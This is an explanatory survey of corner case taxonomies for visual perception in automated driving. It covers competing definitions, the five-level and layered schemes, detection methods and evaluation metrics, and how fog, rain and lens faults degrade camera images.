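# Corner case taxonomies for visual perception in automated driving

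## What counts as a corner case

In automated driving, a corner case is an input or situation that is rare or unforeseen and that matters to the driving task. Examples can include a sofa on a motorway, a block of dead pixels in the camera image, a person who steps out from behind a parked trailer, or snow if the developers only filmed in summer. A corner case taxonomy sorts such inputs into categories, so that engineers can look for them, collect recordings of them and test against them. The best-known taxonomy for camera images, which Jasmin Breitenstein and colleagues published in 2020, has five levels, from single pixels to whole traffic scenarios. Other researchers have since extended it to radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and faults in the learned model itself, and some have tried to replace lists of examples with mathematical definitions.

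These taxonomies concern perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Researchers do not agree on what a corner case is. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) noted that the field still lacked consistent, generally accepted definitions, and the term has not narrowed much since. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the planning part of driving systems, uses it for sensor shifts, unusual objects, rare scenes and dangerous interactions between road users.

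### How a camera image becomes a description

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class label. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical network trained for this. For each pixel, it outputs 19 scores between 0 and 1, one for each class in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities. The classes include road, sidewalk, building, sky, person, car and bicycle. Each pixel gets the class with the highest score, which produces a map the size of the image, divided into regions such as road, sky and car. Object detection, the other common method, produces a list of objects, each with a box around it, a class and a confidence score.

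Researchers grade a segmentation map by comparing it with one labelled by hand. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to a class, divided by the sum of that number, the false positives and the false negatives. If a pedestrian covers 900 pixels and the network labels 1,000 pixels as person, 800 of them correctly, there are 200 false positives and 100 false negatives. The IoU is then 800/1,100, or about 73%. Most benchmarks average this ratio over classes to get the mean intersection over union (mIoU), while the formula used by Bolte and colleagues averages it over the frames of a video. Their network reached 78.4% on Cityscapes, close to the best results of the time.

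Such a network learns from examples instead of following rules written by people. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters until its output matches the hand-drawn labels on thousands of example images. The network's output for a new image depends on how much that image resembles the examples. In statistics, a distribution describes which inputs occur and how often, and an input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution.

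In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman explains the idea with two clusters of training data, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road still damp after rain falls between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far from both, so the system has no basis in the data for any response. His harder case is an event that is a normal part of the world but too rare to appear in the sample, such as an oil spill that makes a road slippery on a dry day. Collecting more of the same data helps only slowly with such events, because there are many kinds of them and each is very unlikely.

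The failures can be mundane. Koopman reports that an early perception system his team tested had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, the settings where people wear yellow. This sort of failure is hard to notice because a segmentation network gives each pixel the class with the highest score, even if no class fits. A kangaroo belongs to none of the 19 classes, so its pixels might be labelled as person or vegetation. Bolte and colleagues pointed out that modern networks also tend to be overconfident, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the object belongs to any class the network has learned.

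A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings at one moment, such as a road with a parked trailer and a person half hidden behind it. A scenario is a sequence of scenes and the actions and events that link them, such as the person stepping into the road. A single image can show a scene but not a scenario, which needs video or another record over time.

### Corner cases, edge cases and their neighbours

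The term "corner case" comes from engineering. Each setting of a machine can be treated as one axis of a space. With one setting at its minimum or maximum, the machine operates at an edge of that space, and with several at their extremes, it operates in a corner. For example, a loudspeaker might distort only when the volume and bass are at maximum and the air is humid. A machine with n settings has 2ⁿ corners. Twenty settings give more than a million, so most corners are never tested.

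The British Standards Institution (BSI) applied this picture to automated driving. Its glossary entry *Corner case* (2020) defines the term as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values within a scenario, while its *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value. The first version of the corner case entry, from January 2020, also required each value to lie within the system's capabilities, so that only the combination posed a challenge. Later versions dropped that requirement, but others have kept something similar. For example, Connected Automated Driving's workshop notes, *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), cite Koopman as saying that corner cases combine normal operational parameters and that not all of them are edge cases.

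The engineering term can therefore mean a case where every parameter is extreme, or one where every parameter is ordinary and only the combination is rare. People who test driving systems seem to want both. In the survey for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 58.9% of the follow-up responses mentioned a lack of diversity in the available corner cases. One respondent asked for a scenario in which a car driving fast at night in heavy fog suddenly meets a black animal crossing the road. Heavy fog is an extreme value, but night and a dark animal are not.

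The meaning of "edge case" has drifted further from its origin. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) quotes Koopman and colleagues, who earlier defined an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention and that the design process has not captured. They conceded that, under this definition, an edge case stops being one as soon as engineers have dealt with it. Vater and colleagues, whom the review also quotes, added the word "novel" to cover things like the e-scooter, which was unfamiliar when it first appeared but did not stay rare for long. They also tied the edge case to a boundary value of a single parameter. More recently, Koopman has dropped parameters from his definition and calls anything missing from the training data or under-represented there an edge case, however common it is in the world.

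Much of the literature ignores these distinctions. Rahmani and colleagues cover both terms in their review because other authors use them interchangeably. For *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) searched six databases and ended up with 110 studies. Their search listed "corner case", "edge case", "dangerous scenario" and "traffic violation" as synonyms for a high-risk scenario. This is sensible for finding every relevant paper, but it makes it less clear what the 110 studies have in common. The clearest usage reserves "edge case" for a rare situation or extreme value that developers already know and can design for, and uses "corner case" more broadly to include unforeseen cases as well.

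Several statistical terms overlap with these. The workshop slides of Koskinen and Barnard (2021) include a handbook definition of an outlier as an observation that lies an abnormal distance from the other values in a random sample. Under this definition, the analyst decides what distance is abnormal. An anomaly is a sample that does not conform to expected normal behaviour, and a novelty is a sample that differs from the data collected so far. According to Bolte and colleagues, if the training data cover normality well enough, any novelty must also be an anomaly. If the data do not, every anomaly is still a novelty, but many novelties are normal things that nobody recorded, such as the first snowfall after a summer of filming.

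None of these labels determines whether the input matters for driving. Even "anomaly" depends on what someone has chosen to call normal. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) cites earlier work that classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some driving systems sold by BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

The term "triggering condition" comes from a different source, the safety standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when no component has failed. The EU-funded CCAM Taxonomy glossary, in its entry *Triggering condition* (2024), describes it as a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction which may lead to a hazardous event. In the entry's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as the vehicle ahead and brakes. The road sign need not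 be rare or strange; it is a triggering condition because of its effect on the system. Rahmani and colleagues treat edge cases as examples of triggering conditions, which seems right for edge cases that set off a hazardous reaction, but not for an odd-looking vehicle that the system handles correctly.

### A relevant object, in a relevant place, that the system cannot predict

In 2019, Bolte and colleagues proposed a definition of a corner case for camera-based perception that later work on taxonomies adopted. It requires a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location", meaning something that the system cannot predict, that matters for driving, and that is in a place where it matters.

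Bolte and colleagues use examples to show the purpose of each condition. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the image may be unpredictable, but it usually has nothing to do with driving, so it is not a relevant object. A pedestrian is a relevant object, but one who behaves erratically far enough from the car and its future path is not in a relevant location. They classify situations that look alarming but that the system can predict as "don't care", reasoning that a driving system which can predict a situation will take suitable action as a matter of course.

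The first two conditions work fairly well, provided that relevance is not treated as a fixed property of a class or a distance. The relevance of a class depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers design a driving system. Koopman mentions stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters, and a car operating there would need to detect aircraft. The relevance of a distance depends on speed. A car at 50 km/h takes about seven seconds to reach a pedestrian 100 metres ahead, while a car at 130 km/h takes less than three. Bolte and colleagues suggest that a real system would estimate the time to collision, which would account for speed.

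Their list of relevant classes is a bigger restriction. In their experiments, they counted only the eight Cityscapes classes of mobile things, such as persons, riders, trains and bicycles. A mattress that has fallen off a truck belongs to none of them. The definition itself doesn't require this limit, which comes from the first implementation, but it leaves much of the meaning of "relevant" to whoever applies it.

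The definition's third condition, that the object must be unpredictable, is difficult to apply. Suppose a woman in dark clothes crosses an unlit street at a steady pace. She is a relevant object in a relevant place, and her movement is very easy to extrapolate. If "predict" refers to how the situation will unfold, she is a "don't care" case, even though the camera may barely register her, the network may label her pixels as road, and the car may hit her. She does count as unpredictable if "predict" also requires the system to detect her. But then any failure to detect a relevant object nearby is a failure of prediction, and the condition means little more than "the system gets it wrong". The detector that Bolte and colleagues built does not follow this broader reading. It discards prediction errors on all pixels that the segmentation has not assigned to a mobile class, so a pedestrian whom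 the network has missed adds nothing to the score.

Schmidt and colleagues call the definition ambiguous because it depends on both which objects are present and where they are. This criticism seems too harsh, because whether something endangers a car depends on where it is, and any definition that left location out would have to bring it back later. A better objection is that the definition is narrower than the taxonomies that use it. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* adopts it word for word, yet the levels in that line of work also include dead pixels and dirt on the windscreen, which are not objects but matter because they may hide one.

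### Four families of definition

Definitions of corner cases for machine learning fall into four groups, depending on whether they are based on the model's error, the input's relevance to the task, its novelty, or its value for training.

Under a model-error definition, a corner case is an input on which the model behaves wrongly. The input need not be rare. A pedestrian in a green shirt in front of a green hedge is an everyday sight, but he is a corner case if the model misses him. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods for AI, describes ways to find such inputs without labelling them first. A tester alters an image in a way that should leave the output unchanged, or change it in a known way, and looks for cases where the output differs from what was expected. The drawback of this definition is that another network, or the same one after retraining, will have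 a different set of corner cases. The survey notes that findings about one model therefore transfer poorly to others.

Task-relevance definitions start from what matters to the application, so a sudden movement two metres from the bumper matters more than the same movement two streets away. Bolte and colleagues' three conditions fit best in this group, although their condition on prediction is closer to a definition based on model error.

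Novelty definitions compare the input with the data that the developers already have, and they cover outliers, anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs. Schmidt and colleagues take this approach, so they exclude perhaps the standard example of a corner case, a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car, because such an input is not new to a perception network trained on plenty of pedestrians. They regard it as a known risk that is difficult because of the short reaction time and the choice of how the car should behave.

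Finally, some authors define a corner case as a sample from which the model would learn a lot. The idea comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which recordings people should label next. Such samples need not be rare, because a varied, representative image may reduce the expected error more than an unusual one would.

The families of definitions often agree. A kangaroo that hops in front of the car is new to a European dataset, relevant, probably misclassified and worth learning from. The definitions agree less about a person printed on a vehicle. For example, a car may carry an advertising banner with a life-size photograph of a woman, which a detector for pedestrians and cyclists reports as a person.

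A detector that reports a woman printed on a van's banner as a pedestrian has found the figure of a person, as it was trained to do, but no person is there. Whether this is an error depends on whether annotators were told to label pictures of people. The mistake is relevant if the van is in the next lane, where a false pedestrian could make the car brake hard in moving traffic, but not if the van is parked across a square. On a narrow reading of Bolte and colleagues' definition, the banner is not a corner case, because the printed woman moves exactly as the van does and the van is predictable. Novelty depends on where the developers filmed, since such banners are ordinary data in a city full of printed buses. The value for training is also uncertain. More examples would help if something in the image, such as the flat surface or the edge of the van around the figure, shows that the figure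 is a picture, but a small, blurred crop may contain no such cue.

The choice affects which recordings a team keeps. A search for novelty in that city would miss the banner, whereas a search for false alarms would find it. Koopman comes close to merging the two approaches when he argues that, absent an equipment defect, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows that it met something on which it had too little training. This is a good rule for engineers because it stops a company from excusing a failure as a freak event, but as a definition it assumes the cause of the mistake instead of leaving it to be investigated. The model may also have erred because the image carried too little information, in which case more training data of the same kind might not help.

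### Scoring a corner case detector

A corner case detector usually gives each pixel or image a score, where higher means more suspicious, and raises an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more corner cases but also raises more false alarms. Two measures describe this trade-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen corner case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs that set off a false alarm at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of corner cases, so lower is better.

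A low false positive rate can mislead when corner cases are rare. If a lost tyre covers 2,000 of an image's two million pixels, a detector with an FPR95 of 5% (a 5% false positive rate when it detects 95% of corner-case pixels) flags 1,900 pixels of tyre and about 100,000 pixels of ordinary street.

Both measures need test data in which corner cases are already labelled. In 2019 Bolte and colleagues knew of no such dataset for driving and could only show examples. Later benchmarks supply labels, but these depend on what each benchmark counts as a corner case, so a high AUROC for finding unknown objects does not show how well the same detector would find fog. The meaning of FPR95 also depends on which group a study treats as positive, the one the detector is supposed to catch. Swapping the groups and reversing the score to match leaves AUROC unchanged. FPR95 measures the rate of false alarms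 when corner cases are the positive class. If ordinary images are the positive class, it measures how often corner cases are mistaken for ordinary images, which is the more dangerous error for a car on the road.

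## The five levels and their regrouping into layers

The scheme Breitenstein and colleagues published in 2020 sorts corner cases into five levels, according to what a detector would have to pick up. A year later, *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* added example situations for every subtype, written so that a team could stage and record them. The examples in the table come from that paper, and the definitions combine its wording with the summary by Schmidt and colleagues.

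| Level | Subtype | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Local outlier | One or a few pixels have values outside the expected range | A camera has dead pixels after a fall |
| Pixel | Global outlier | Many pixels have values outside the expected range | The sun at the end of a tunnel overexposes the image |
| Domain | Domain shift | Images look different in a lasting way, while the kinds of object stay the same | Heavy snow lies in the city |
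| Object | Single-point anomaly | An object is of a kind absent from the training data | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | A known object is in an unusual place | A storm has blown a tree onto the street |
| Scene | Collective anomaly | Known objects appear in an unusual number | A demonstration fills the city centre |
| Scenario | Risky scenario | The training data contain similar events, but a collision is possible | The car overtakes a cyclist on a street with no cycle lane |
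| Scenario | Novel scenario | The event is absent from the training data but adds no danger | The car joins a motorway for the first time |
| Scenario | Anomalous scenario | The event is absent from the training data and very dangerous | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The levels run from pixel to scenario in order of "theoretical complexity", meaning how hard corner cases at each level should be to detect in principle. A dead pixel is a wrong value at one spot, while snow changes the look of the whole image. A bear's pixels may all be plausible, so a detector has to establish that together they form something outside the classes it has learned. The fallen tree belongs to a familiar class, and only its position relative to the road is odd. The person behind the trailer may look ordinary in every frame, and the danger appears only when several frames are viewed in sequence.

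The order moves from part of the image to the whole, from how things look to what they mean, and from one frame to many, though none of these changes is quite steady. Snow affects the whole image, while the bear, one level higher, takes up a small part of it. Time also matters at the lowest level, where the 2021 paper recommends video for dead pixels because the street moves across the image as the car drives, while a dead pixel stays in place.

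Training data provides a better argument for the order. Developers can simulate any number of dead pixels and train a network to find them. They can't do this with unknown objects, because a network trained on pictures of bears and lost mattresses may learn to find only those. Dangerous scenarios are harder still, because their variety is unlimited and recording them may put people at risk. But the scene level doesn't fit the pattern, because finding its corner cases seems easier than finding unknown objects. The objects in these scenes are known, so ordinary labelled data is enough for training, and the paper suggests that a detector could find unusual crowds by counting the people and applying a threshold.

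### Whether measurements support the order

The 2021 paper reports no experiments, so the order rests on this kind of reasoning. The closest thing to a test is in *What Does Really Count?*, where Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) ran one segmentation network on a small set of corner cases from Cityscapes. They picked three images by hand for each type and left out scenarios, which need video. The network had an mIoU of 80.2% on the full validation set.

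It did about as well on the object-level images, scoring 80.1%, its best result on any type. It scored 78.0% on collective anomalies, 76.2% on contextual anomalies, and between 78% and 80% on faults that the 2020 scheme would put at the pixel level. It scored only 54.1% on domain-level images. If difficulty rose with the level, it should have scored lower on the object and scene images than on the domain images, but it scored more than 20 points higher.

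This is weak evidence against the order. The researchers used only three images per type and, because Cityscapes had no hardware faults, simulated one with motion blur. The mIoU also hardly changes when the network gets a small object wrong, which makes the object-level results look better than they should. Breitenstein and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving errors more weight in crowded or nearby parts of the image, but the object level still came out best and the domain level worst. Most importantly, they measured how much each corner case damages the segmentation, whereas the order is about how hard it is to detect that something is wrong. A snowstorm can ruin the segmentation and still be very easy to detect.

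Detection results don't follow the order of the levels either. Schmidt and colleagues separated most domain shifts from ordinary Cityscapes images with an AUROC above 99%, but the same approach could not reliably detect small patches of white pixels, which belong one level lower. Their method averages a network's internal features over the whole image, so a small patch is likely to have little effect on the result. Difficulty also varied widely within one level. The AUROC for simulated fog rose from 68% at the lightest setting to 98.5% at the densest.

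A fair test would need a common score for all levels, which is hard to construct because the detectors must produce different outputs. Overexposure needs only a yes or no for the whole image, an unknown object needs a map of the suspicious pixels, and a dangerous scenario also needs a point in time. The 2021 paper suggests combining these into one measure with some kind of average but doesn't work out how. Until someone does, the order is best treated as a guess about which problems will need more information, and as a poor guide to which corner cases a given detector will miss.

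### Five families of detection method

After identifying a corner case's level, a developer still needs a way to detect it. The 2021 paper sorts deep learning methods into five families: reconstruction, prediction, generative methods, confidence scores and feature extraction. Most of these methods use only ordinary data for training. The paper describes this as the most effective approach at present, because no large dataset contains every type of corner case.

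A reconstruction method compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary streets, it should rebuild them well and a bear badly, and the difference between the original and the copy serves as the score. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that this assumes the model will fail on anomalies. A model that is good at copying edges and textures in general might also rebuild the bear well.

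Generative methods produce new images or judge how closely an image resembles the training data. One such method redraws the street from the segmentation map. If the network has labelled a sofa as road, the redrawn image shows bare road where the camera recorded a sofa, and this mismatch reveals the error. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) groups generative methods with reconstruction because both score an input by this kind of deviation. Prediction methods, such as the detector of Bolte and colleagues, forecast the next video frame from the previous ones and compare the forecast with the frame the camera records.

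Confidence-score methods use the network's own uncertainty. The simplest sets a threshold on each pixel's highest class score, but modern networks tend to be overconfident, which makes these scores less reliable. Others train an extra branch of the network to estimate its confidence, or run several versions of the network and measure how much they disagree, which approximates Bayesian inference. Feature-extraction methods take numbers computed inside a network and either classify the image from them directly or measure how far they are from those of ordinary images.

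Each family of detection methods applies to more than one level. The paper recommends feature extraction for overexposure and domain shifts, generative methods for domain shifts and unknown objects, and confidence scores for unknown objects and misplaced ones. It recommends prediction for scenarios, the highest level, and for dead pixels, which belong to the lowest. Reconstruction can be used at any level, though the paper reports weaker results from it for objects and scenarios. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, uses the same five families to classify detectors for lidar, radar and combinations of sensors.

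### From levels to layers

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein et al., 2021) extended the scheme to lidar and radar, for which "pixel level" means little because lidar produces point clouds and radar produces echoes. It also regrouped the levels into three layers. The sensor layer covers problems in how a sensor records the world, the content layer covers what a single recording shows, and the temporal layer covers what only a series of recordings can show. A separate method layer covers errors in the learned model itself.

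Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, reproduce the overview from which these examples come:

| Layer | Level | Level in the 2020 scheme | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | Pixel | Lidar: broken mirror. Camera: dead pixel. Radar: low voltage |
| Sensor | Physical | Pixel | Lidar: black cars disappear. Camera: dirt on the lens. Radar: interference |
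| Content | Domain | Domain | Snow or rain; a move from Europe to the United States |
| Content | Object | Object | An animal; a dust cloud |
| Content | Scene | Scene | A tree on the street; a demonstration |
| Temporal | Scenario | Scenario | A person breaks a traffic rule; a car accident |

Heidecker and colleagues split the pixel level in two by cause, separating hardware faults from physical effects. The 2020 scheme had divided it by extent, into local and global outliers. A dead pixel and a speck of dirt were both local outliers, but the dead pixel now counts as a hardware fault and the dirt as a physical effect. Dirt and overexposure, which used to be in different subtypes, are now both on the physical level.

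Sorting corner cases by cause helps in choosing a response. A workshop can replace a broken camera, and a washer jet can clean a lens. Glare from a sunset can't be repaired, but *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein et al., 2021) suggests that the system can rely more on its other sensors until the car turns a corner. The drawback is that sorting by cause ignores how much of the image is affected. A speck that might hide one distant pedestrian and mud that covers the whole lens are both physical-level corner cases.

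Researchers have dealt with this by mixing the schemes. Bogdoll and colleagues classify their glare example as "physical level" and "global outlier", taking the level from the 2021 scheme and the subtype from the 2020 one. The 2022 ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary for generating test scenarios, keeps the three layers but puts the 2020 levels underneath them, which restores the pixel level. In 2026, *ExceptionDrive* still cites both papers when it describes the range of corner cases. Anyone comparing counts from two studies therefore needs to check which version each used.

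The lidar examples also show that a corner case label depends on the sensor as well as the event. Dark paint may reflect so little of a laser pulse that a black car leaves a hole in the point cloud, while a camera in daylight records the same car normally. The car is then a corner case only for the lidar. A recording made with several sensors would need a separate set of labels for each, or a rule for when one sensor's problem counts as a problem for the vehicle.

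### One kangaroo, four labels

Suppose a kangaroo jumps onto a foggy road in front of a car whose camera lens is dirty, and the developers trained the system in Germany in clear weather. Under the 2020 scheme, the dirt is a local outlier at the pixel level and the fog is a domain shift. The kangaroo is a single-point anomaly at the object level. Its jump into the car's path is an anomalous scenario, because it is dangerous and nothing like it is in the training data. Under the 2021 scheme, the dirt moves to the physical level of the sensor layer. The content layer includes the fog, at the domain level, and the kangaroo, at the object level. The jump is in the temporal layer.

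Most of the labels change if the developer is Australian and the training data include plenty of kangaroos and foggy mornings. The fog is no longer a shift, the kangaroo is a known object, and the jump becomes a risky scenario because the training data contain similar events. Only the dirt keeps its label. Someone who has the video but knows nothing about the training data therefore can't apply most of the scheme.

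The recording could get all four labels or just one. In the descriptions that Bogdoll and colleagues propose, each of the three worked cases has one level and one type, followed by details of the road users and the surroundings. Their glare example also contains an oncoming vehicle and a pedestrian crossing the road ahead, which are recorded in the details, while the label covers only the glare. A count by label would therefore miss the pedestrian. The paper gives no rule for choosing the label when several would fit.

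One possible rule is to label a recording with the highest level that applies. The kangaroo recording would then count as a scenario, but so would nearly every other recorded event that matters to the driving, leaving the lower levels almost empty. Another is to label the recording by whatever caused the system to fail. In a simulator, engineers could look for the cause by cleaning the lens, lifting the fog or removing the kangaroo one at a time and running the event again. But the system may cope with a dirty lens, fog or a kangaroo separately and fail only when they occur together. That combination is a corner case in the original engineering sense, and a single label would hide it.

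Whether each recording gets one label or every label that applies affects the numbers a company would report. If 100 recordings each contain fog, an unknown animal or both, and 60 show fog and 50 show an animal, then ten show both. If each recording gets only the label for its highest level, the company reports 50 animals and 50 cases of fog, which leaves ten foggy recordings out of the fog count. If every label counts, it reports 110 corner cases in 100 recordings. With two labels, readers can still work out the overlap from the totals, but with more they generally can't. Five levels allow 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1), and a collection could have thousands of examples at every level and still lack a combination that makes the car fail.

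Some evidence suggests that combinations of corner cases deserve their own tests. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, and tried two networks built to find unknown objects. They measured FPR95, the share of non-obstacle pixels wrongly flagged as obstacles when 95% of obstacle pixels are detected. For the first network, it rose from 26% to 45% in light fog, then fell to 41% in the densest fog. For the second, it stayed between 15% and 18% throughout. Testing fog and obstacles separately would not have shown which network would struggle more with obstacles in fog.

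Multiple labels seem the better choice, as long as the team counts recordings and combinations as well as labels. This requires more annotation, and some corner cases will have more than one place in the table.

### Doubtful placements

Even when a corner case can have several labels, someone has to decide which ones apply, and the 2021 paper puts some of its examples at surprising levels. In one, the car's camera sees the shadow of a pedestrian who is about to cross but is still hidden behind a wall. The paper puts this at the object level, which has some justification, since a shadow isn't one of the classes a segmentation network learns and it is visible in a single frame. But the scenario level seems a better fit, because the shadow matters as a sign that a person may be about to appear. Bogdoll and colleagues, who include two of the 2021 paper's authors, put a pedestrian temporarily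 hidden at a junction at the scenario level, as a risky scenario. Their pedestrian is visible before disappearing, so the system can use earlier frames, while the shadow has to be interpreted without them, but the danger is the same in both cases.

The paper also classifies left-hand traffic strangely. It calls a drive from continental Europe through the Channel Tunnel to Britain a domain shift, which by definition changes how images look but not their content. British cars look much like French ones but drive on the other side of the road, and known objects in unusual places are contextual anomalies.

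The method that Breitenstein and colleagues used in 2023 illustrates the difficulty. They mapped where each class usually appears in the Cityscapes images, all recorded in right-hand traffic, and gave extra weight to objects in unlikely places as one sign of a corner case. People appear slightly more often on the right of the image, probably because the nearer pavement is on that side. In Britain the pattern would be reversed, and a detector built on such a map could repeatedly flag ordinary pedestrians. The best defence of the paper's choice is that the change is lasting and affects the whole country, so it makes sense to retrain the system for Britain instead of raising an alarm at every car. If that is the reason, though, the classification depends on how long the change lasts, and the definition by appearance should be dropped.

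Parked cars appear at two levels. A car on the pavement is a contextual anomaly. A small car parked at right angles to the others to fit a tight space is a novel scenario, because it looks from a distance as if it is pulling out, and it becomes clear that it is parked only when the viewer gets closer. The distinction is justified here, since the first case can be recognised from one frame and the second needs several. Classifying an open level crossing as a novel scenario would be harder to defend, because one frame can show both the tracks and the raised gates.

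People are harder to classify than cars. The 2021 paper puts someone on crutches at the object level, and Bogdoll and colleagues do the same with a pedestrian in costume. The overview by Heidecker and colleagues lists people on a billboard at the scene level, among known objects in unusual places or numbers. A real person in a costume is therefore an unknown object, and a picture of a person is a known one. This makes sense for detection, because the billboard, like the van's banner, shows the figure the network was trained to detect, while the costume may hide it. For driving, the classification is backwards, since the car has to avoid the person in the costume and can ignore the billboard.

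Schmidt and colleagues call classification by example subjective. This criticism fits the shadow and British traffic examples, where two careful annotators could read the same definitions and choose different levels. It applies less well to the parked cars, because asking how many frames a detector needs gives a clear answer. A team that wants comparable labels could settle many disputes by writing down questions before annotation starts, such as whether one frame is enough, whether the training data contain the class, and whether the change will still be there in an hour.

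## Degraded images and changed surroundings: the pixel and domain levels

At the pixel level, a local outlier such as a leaf on the windscreen spoils a small part of the camera image, while a global outlier such as glare spoils much or all of it. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* also counts the badly adjusted headlights of an oncoming car as a global outlier. Domain shifts include nightfall, snow, arrival in another country, and driving in the countryside when the car's developers filmed only in cities.

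### What reaches the network

A dead pixel has the same value in every frame, for example black, whatever is in front of the camera. The pixels around it are still correct, so the network often still labels them correctly. Dirt covers more pixels and is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it appears as a smear with no clear edge. A leaf in front of the lens adds colour and texture, so the network may report vegetation in the middle of the road.

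Overexposure destroys information in a different way. Suppose a white van is just bright enough to reach 255, the sensor's maximum, and the sky behind it is three times as bright. Both are recorded as 255, so the outline between them disappears, and no later processing of that frame can recover it.

In a domain shift, most pixel values are individually normal but no longer indicate the same classes. Asphalt with values around 90 in summer might have values around 220 under snow, values that belonged to white walls and bright sky in the training images. The road is still sharp and in the right place, and a person would probably find it, but the network makes mistakes because the link it learned between appearance and class no longer holds. Unfamiliar road markings or building materials abroad can cause the same kind of mistake, even in perfect light.

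Fog changes the meaning of the values and also removes information. Researchers often study it with Foggy Cityscapes, which *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes as Cityscapes images with fog added from a physical model and a map of distances. In the usual model, a fraction t of an object's light reaches the camera and the fog supplies the rest:

recorded value = t × true value + (1 − t) × fog value, where t = e^(−βd)

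Here d is the distance and β the fog density. *Bridge* (2026) tests object detectors at β = 0.02, that dataset's hardest setting. If d is in metres, a dark coat with a pixel value of 40 in front of a wall with a value of 120 differs from it by 80 in clear air. The difference falls to 54 at 20 metres, where the person looks paler than usual, and to only 11 at 100 metres, where the person almost blends into the wall.

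In real images, different adverse conditions cause different errors. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) published *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 labelled street images from Switzerland, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. They trained a separate copy of one network on each condition and tested it on the same condition. The IoU for people was 53.5% in fog and 78.2% in snow, probably because fog lowers the contrast of small, distant figures. The IoU for pavements was lowest in snow, which makes them look like the road. The IoU for the sky was 84.2% at night and above 97% in every other condition.

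### Rain on the glass and rain on the street

Rain can cause corner cases at either level. A drop on the lens is a local outlier that bends the light and leaves a blurred, distorted patch in the image. A wet street is a domain shift, with darker asphalt and reflections of lamps and cars. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, note that networks easily confuse a wet pavement with the road.

Some experiments isolate one effect of rain. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) used two cameras mounted close together, one with a wet lens and the other with a dry one. Both recorded the same street, so their images differed almost entirely because of the water on the glass. The apparatus in *Rainy screens* (2020) also reproduces only what sticks to the glass, and the paper acknowledges that it can't reproduce weather that changes the objects themselves. Rain Cityscapes, a synthetic dataset, instead adds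 falling streaks and haze.

Rain streaks are hard to classify. Each one covers a few pixels and is gone almost at once, like a local outlier at the pixel level. But the streaks are in the air, not on the camera, and as a group they last as long as the shower and affect the whole view, so the domain level seems to fit them better.

ACDC doesn't separate these effects. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted their camera in front of the windscreen in clear weather and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Their rain images therefore show a wet street through glass that may have drops on it, while the matching clear images were taken without the glass. A low score on the rain images could come from the wet street, the drops or the glass.

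An annotator can classify a problem as pixel-level if a clean, dry lens would remove it. If the car has two cameras, comparing their images can often show whether it would, because the drops sit in different places on each lens. In a heavy shower, cleaning would usually remove only part of the problem, so the recording should get both the pixel-level and domain-level labels.

Cleaning the lens wouldn't remove glare at night, so classifying glare requires a different test. The 2021 paper puts dazzling headlights at the pixel level, but a busy street in the rain and dark with many oncoming cars at the domain level. Duration can separate the two, since the glare from one car passes in seconds while the darkness lasts, but this distinction is less clear in a steady stream of traffic, where the glare lasts too.

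### Labels for faults, distances for shifts

A program can simulate a dead pixel by setting one position in an image to black. The image then needs no manual labeling, because the position is already known. The 2021 paper suggests adding "dead pixel" as a class to a segmentation network, which would then locate the faults. Lens contamination takes more work, but it can also be simulated and labeled. The dataset in *Raindrops on Windshield* (2021) has 8,190 images, 3,390 of them with drops, and masks that mark where the drops are. *Raindrops on Windshield* also provides a program that draws artificial drops on other images.

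This works because faults of one type vary little, but it works less well across types. *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) cites earlier experiments in which image classifiers trained on one type of noise performed poorly on others. A detector trained on single black pixels may therefore miss a whole column stuck at green, so developers need a list of the faults their camera can have, which is at least feasible for known hardware. Overexposure is harder to train for, because in 2021 no driving dataset had labels for it, and a tunnel exit can be too bright in one part of the frame and too dark in another.

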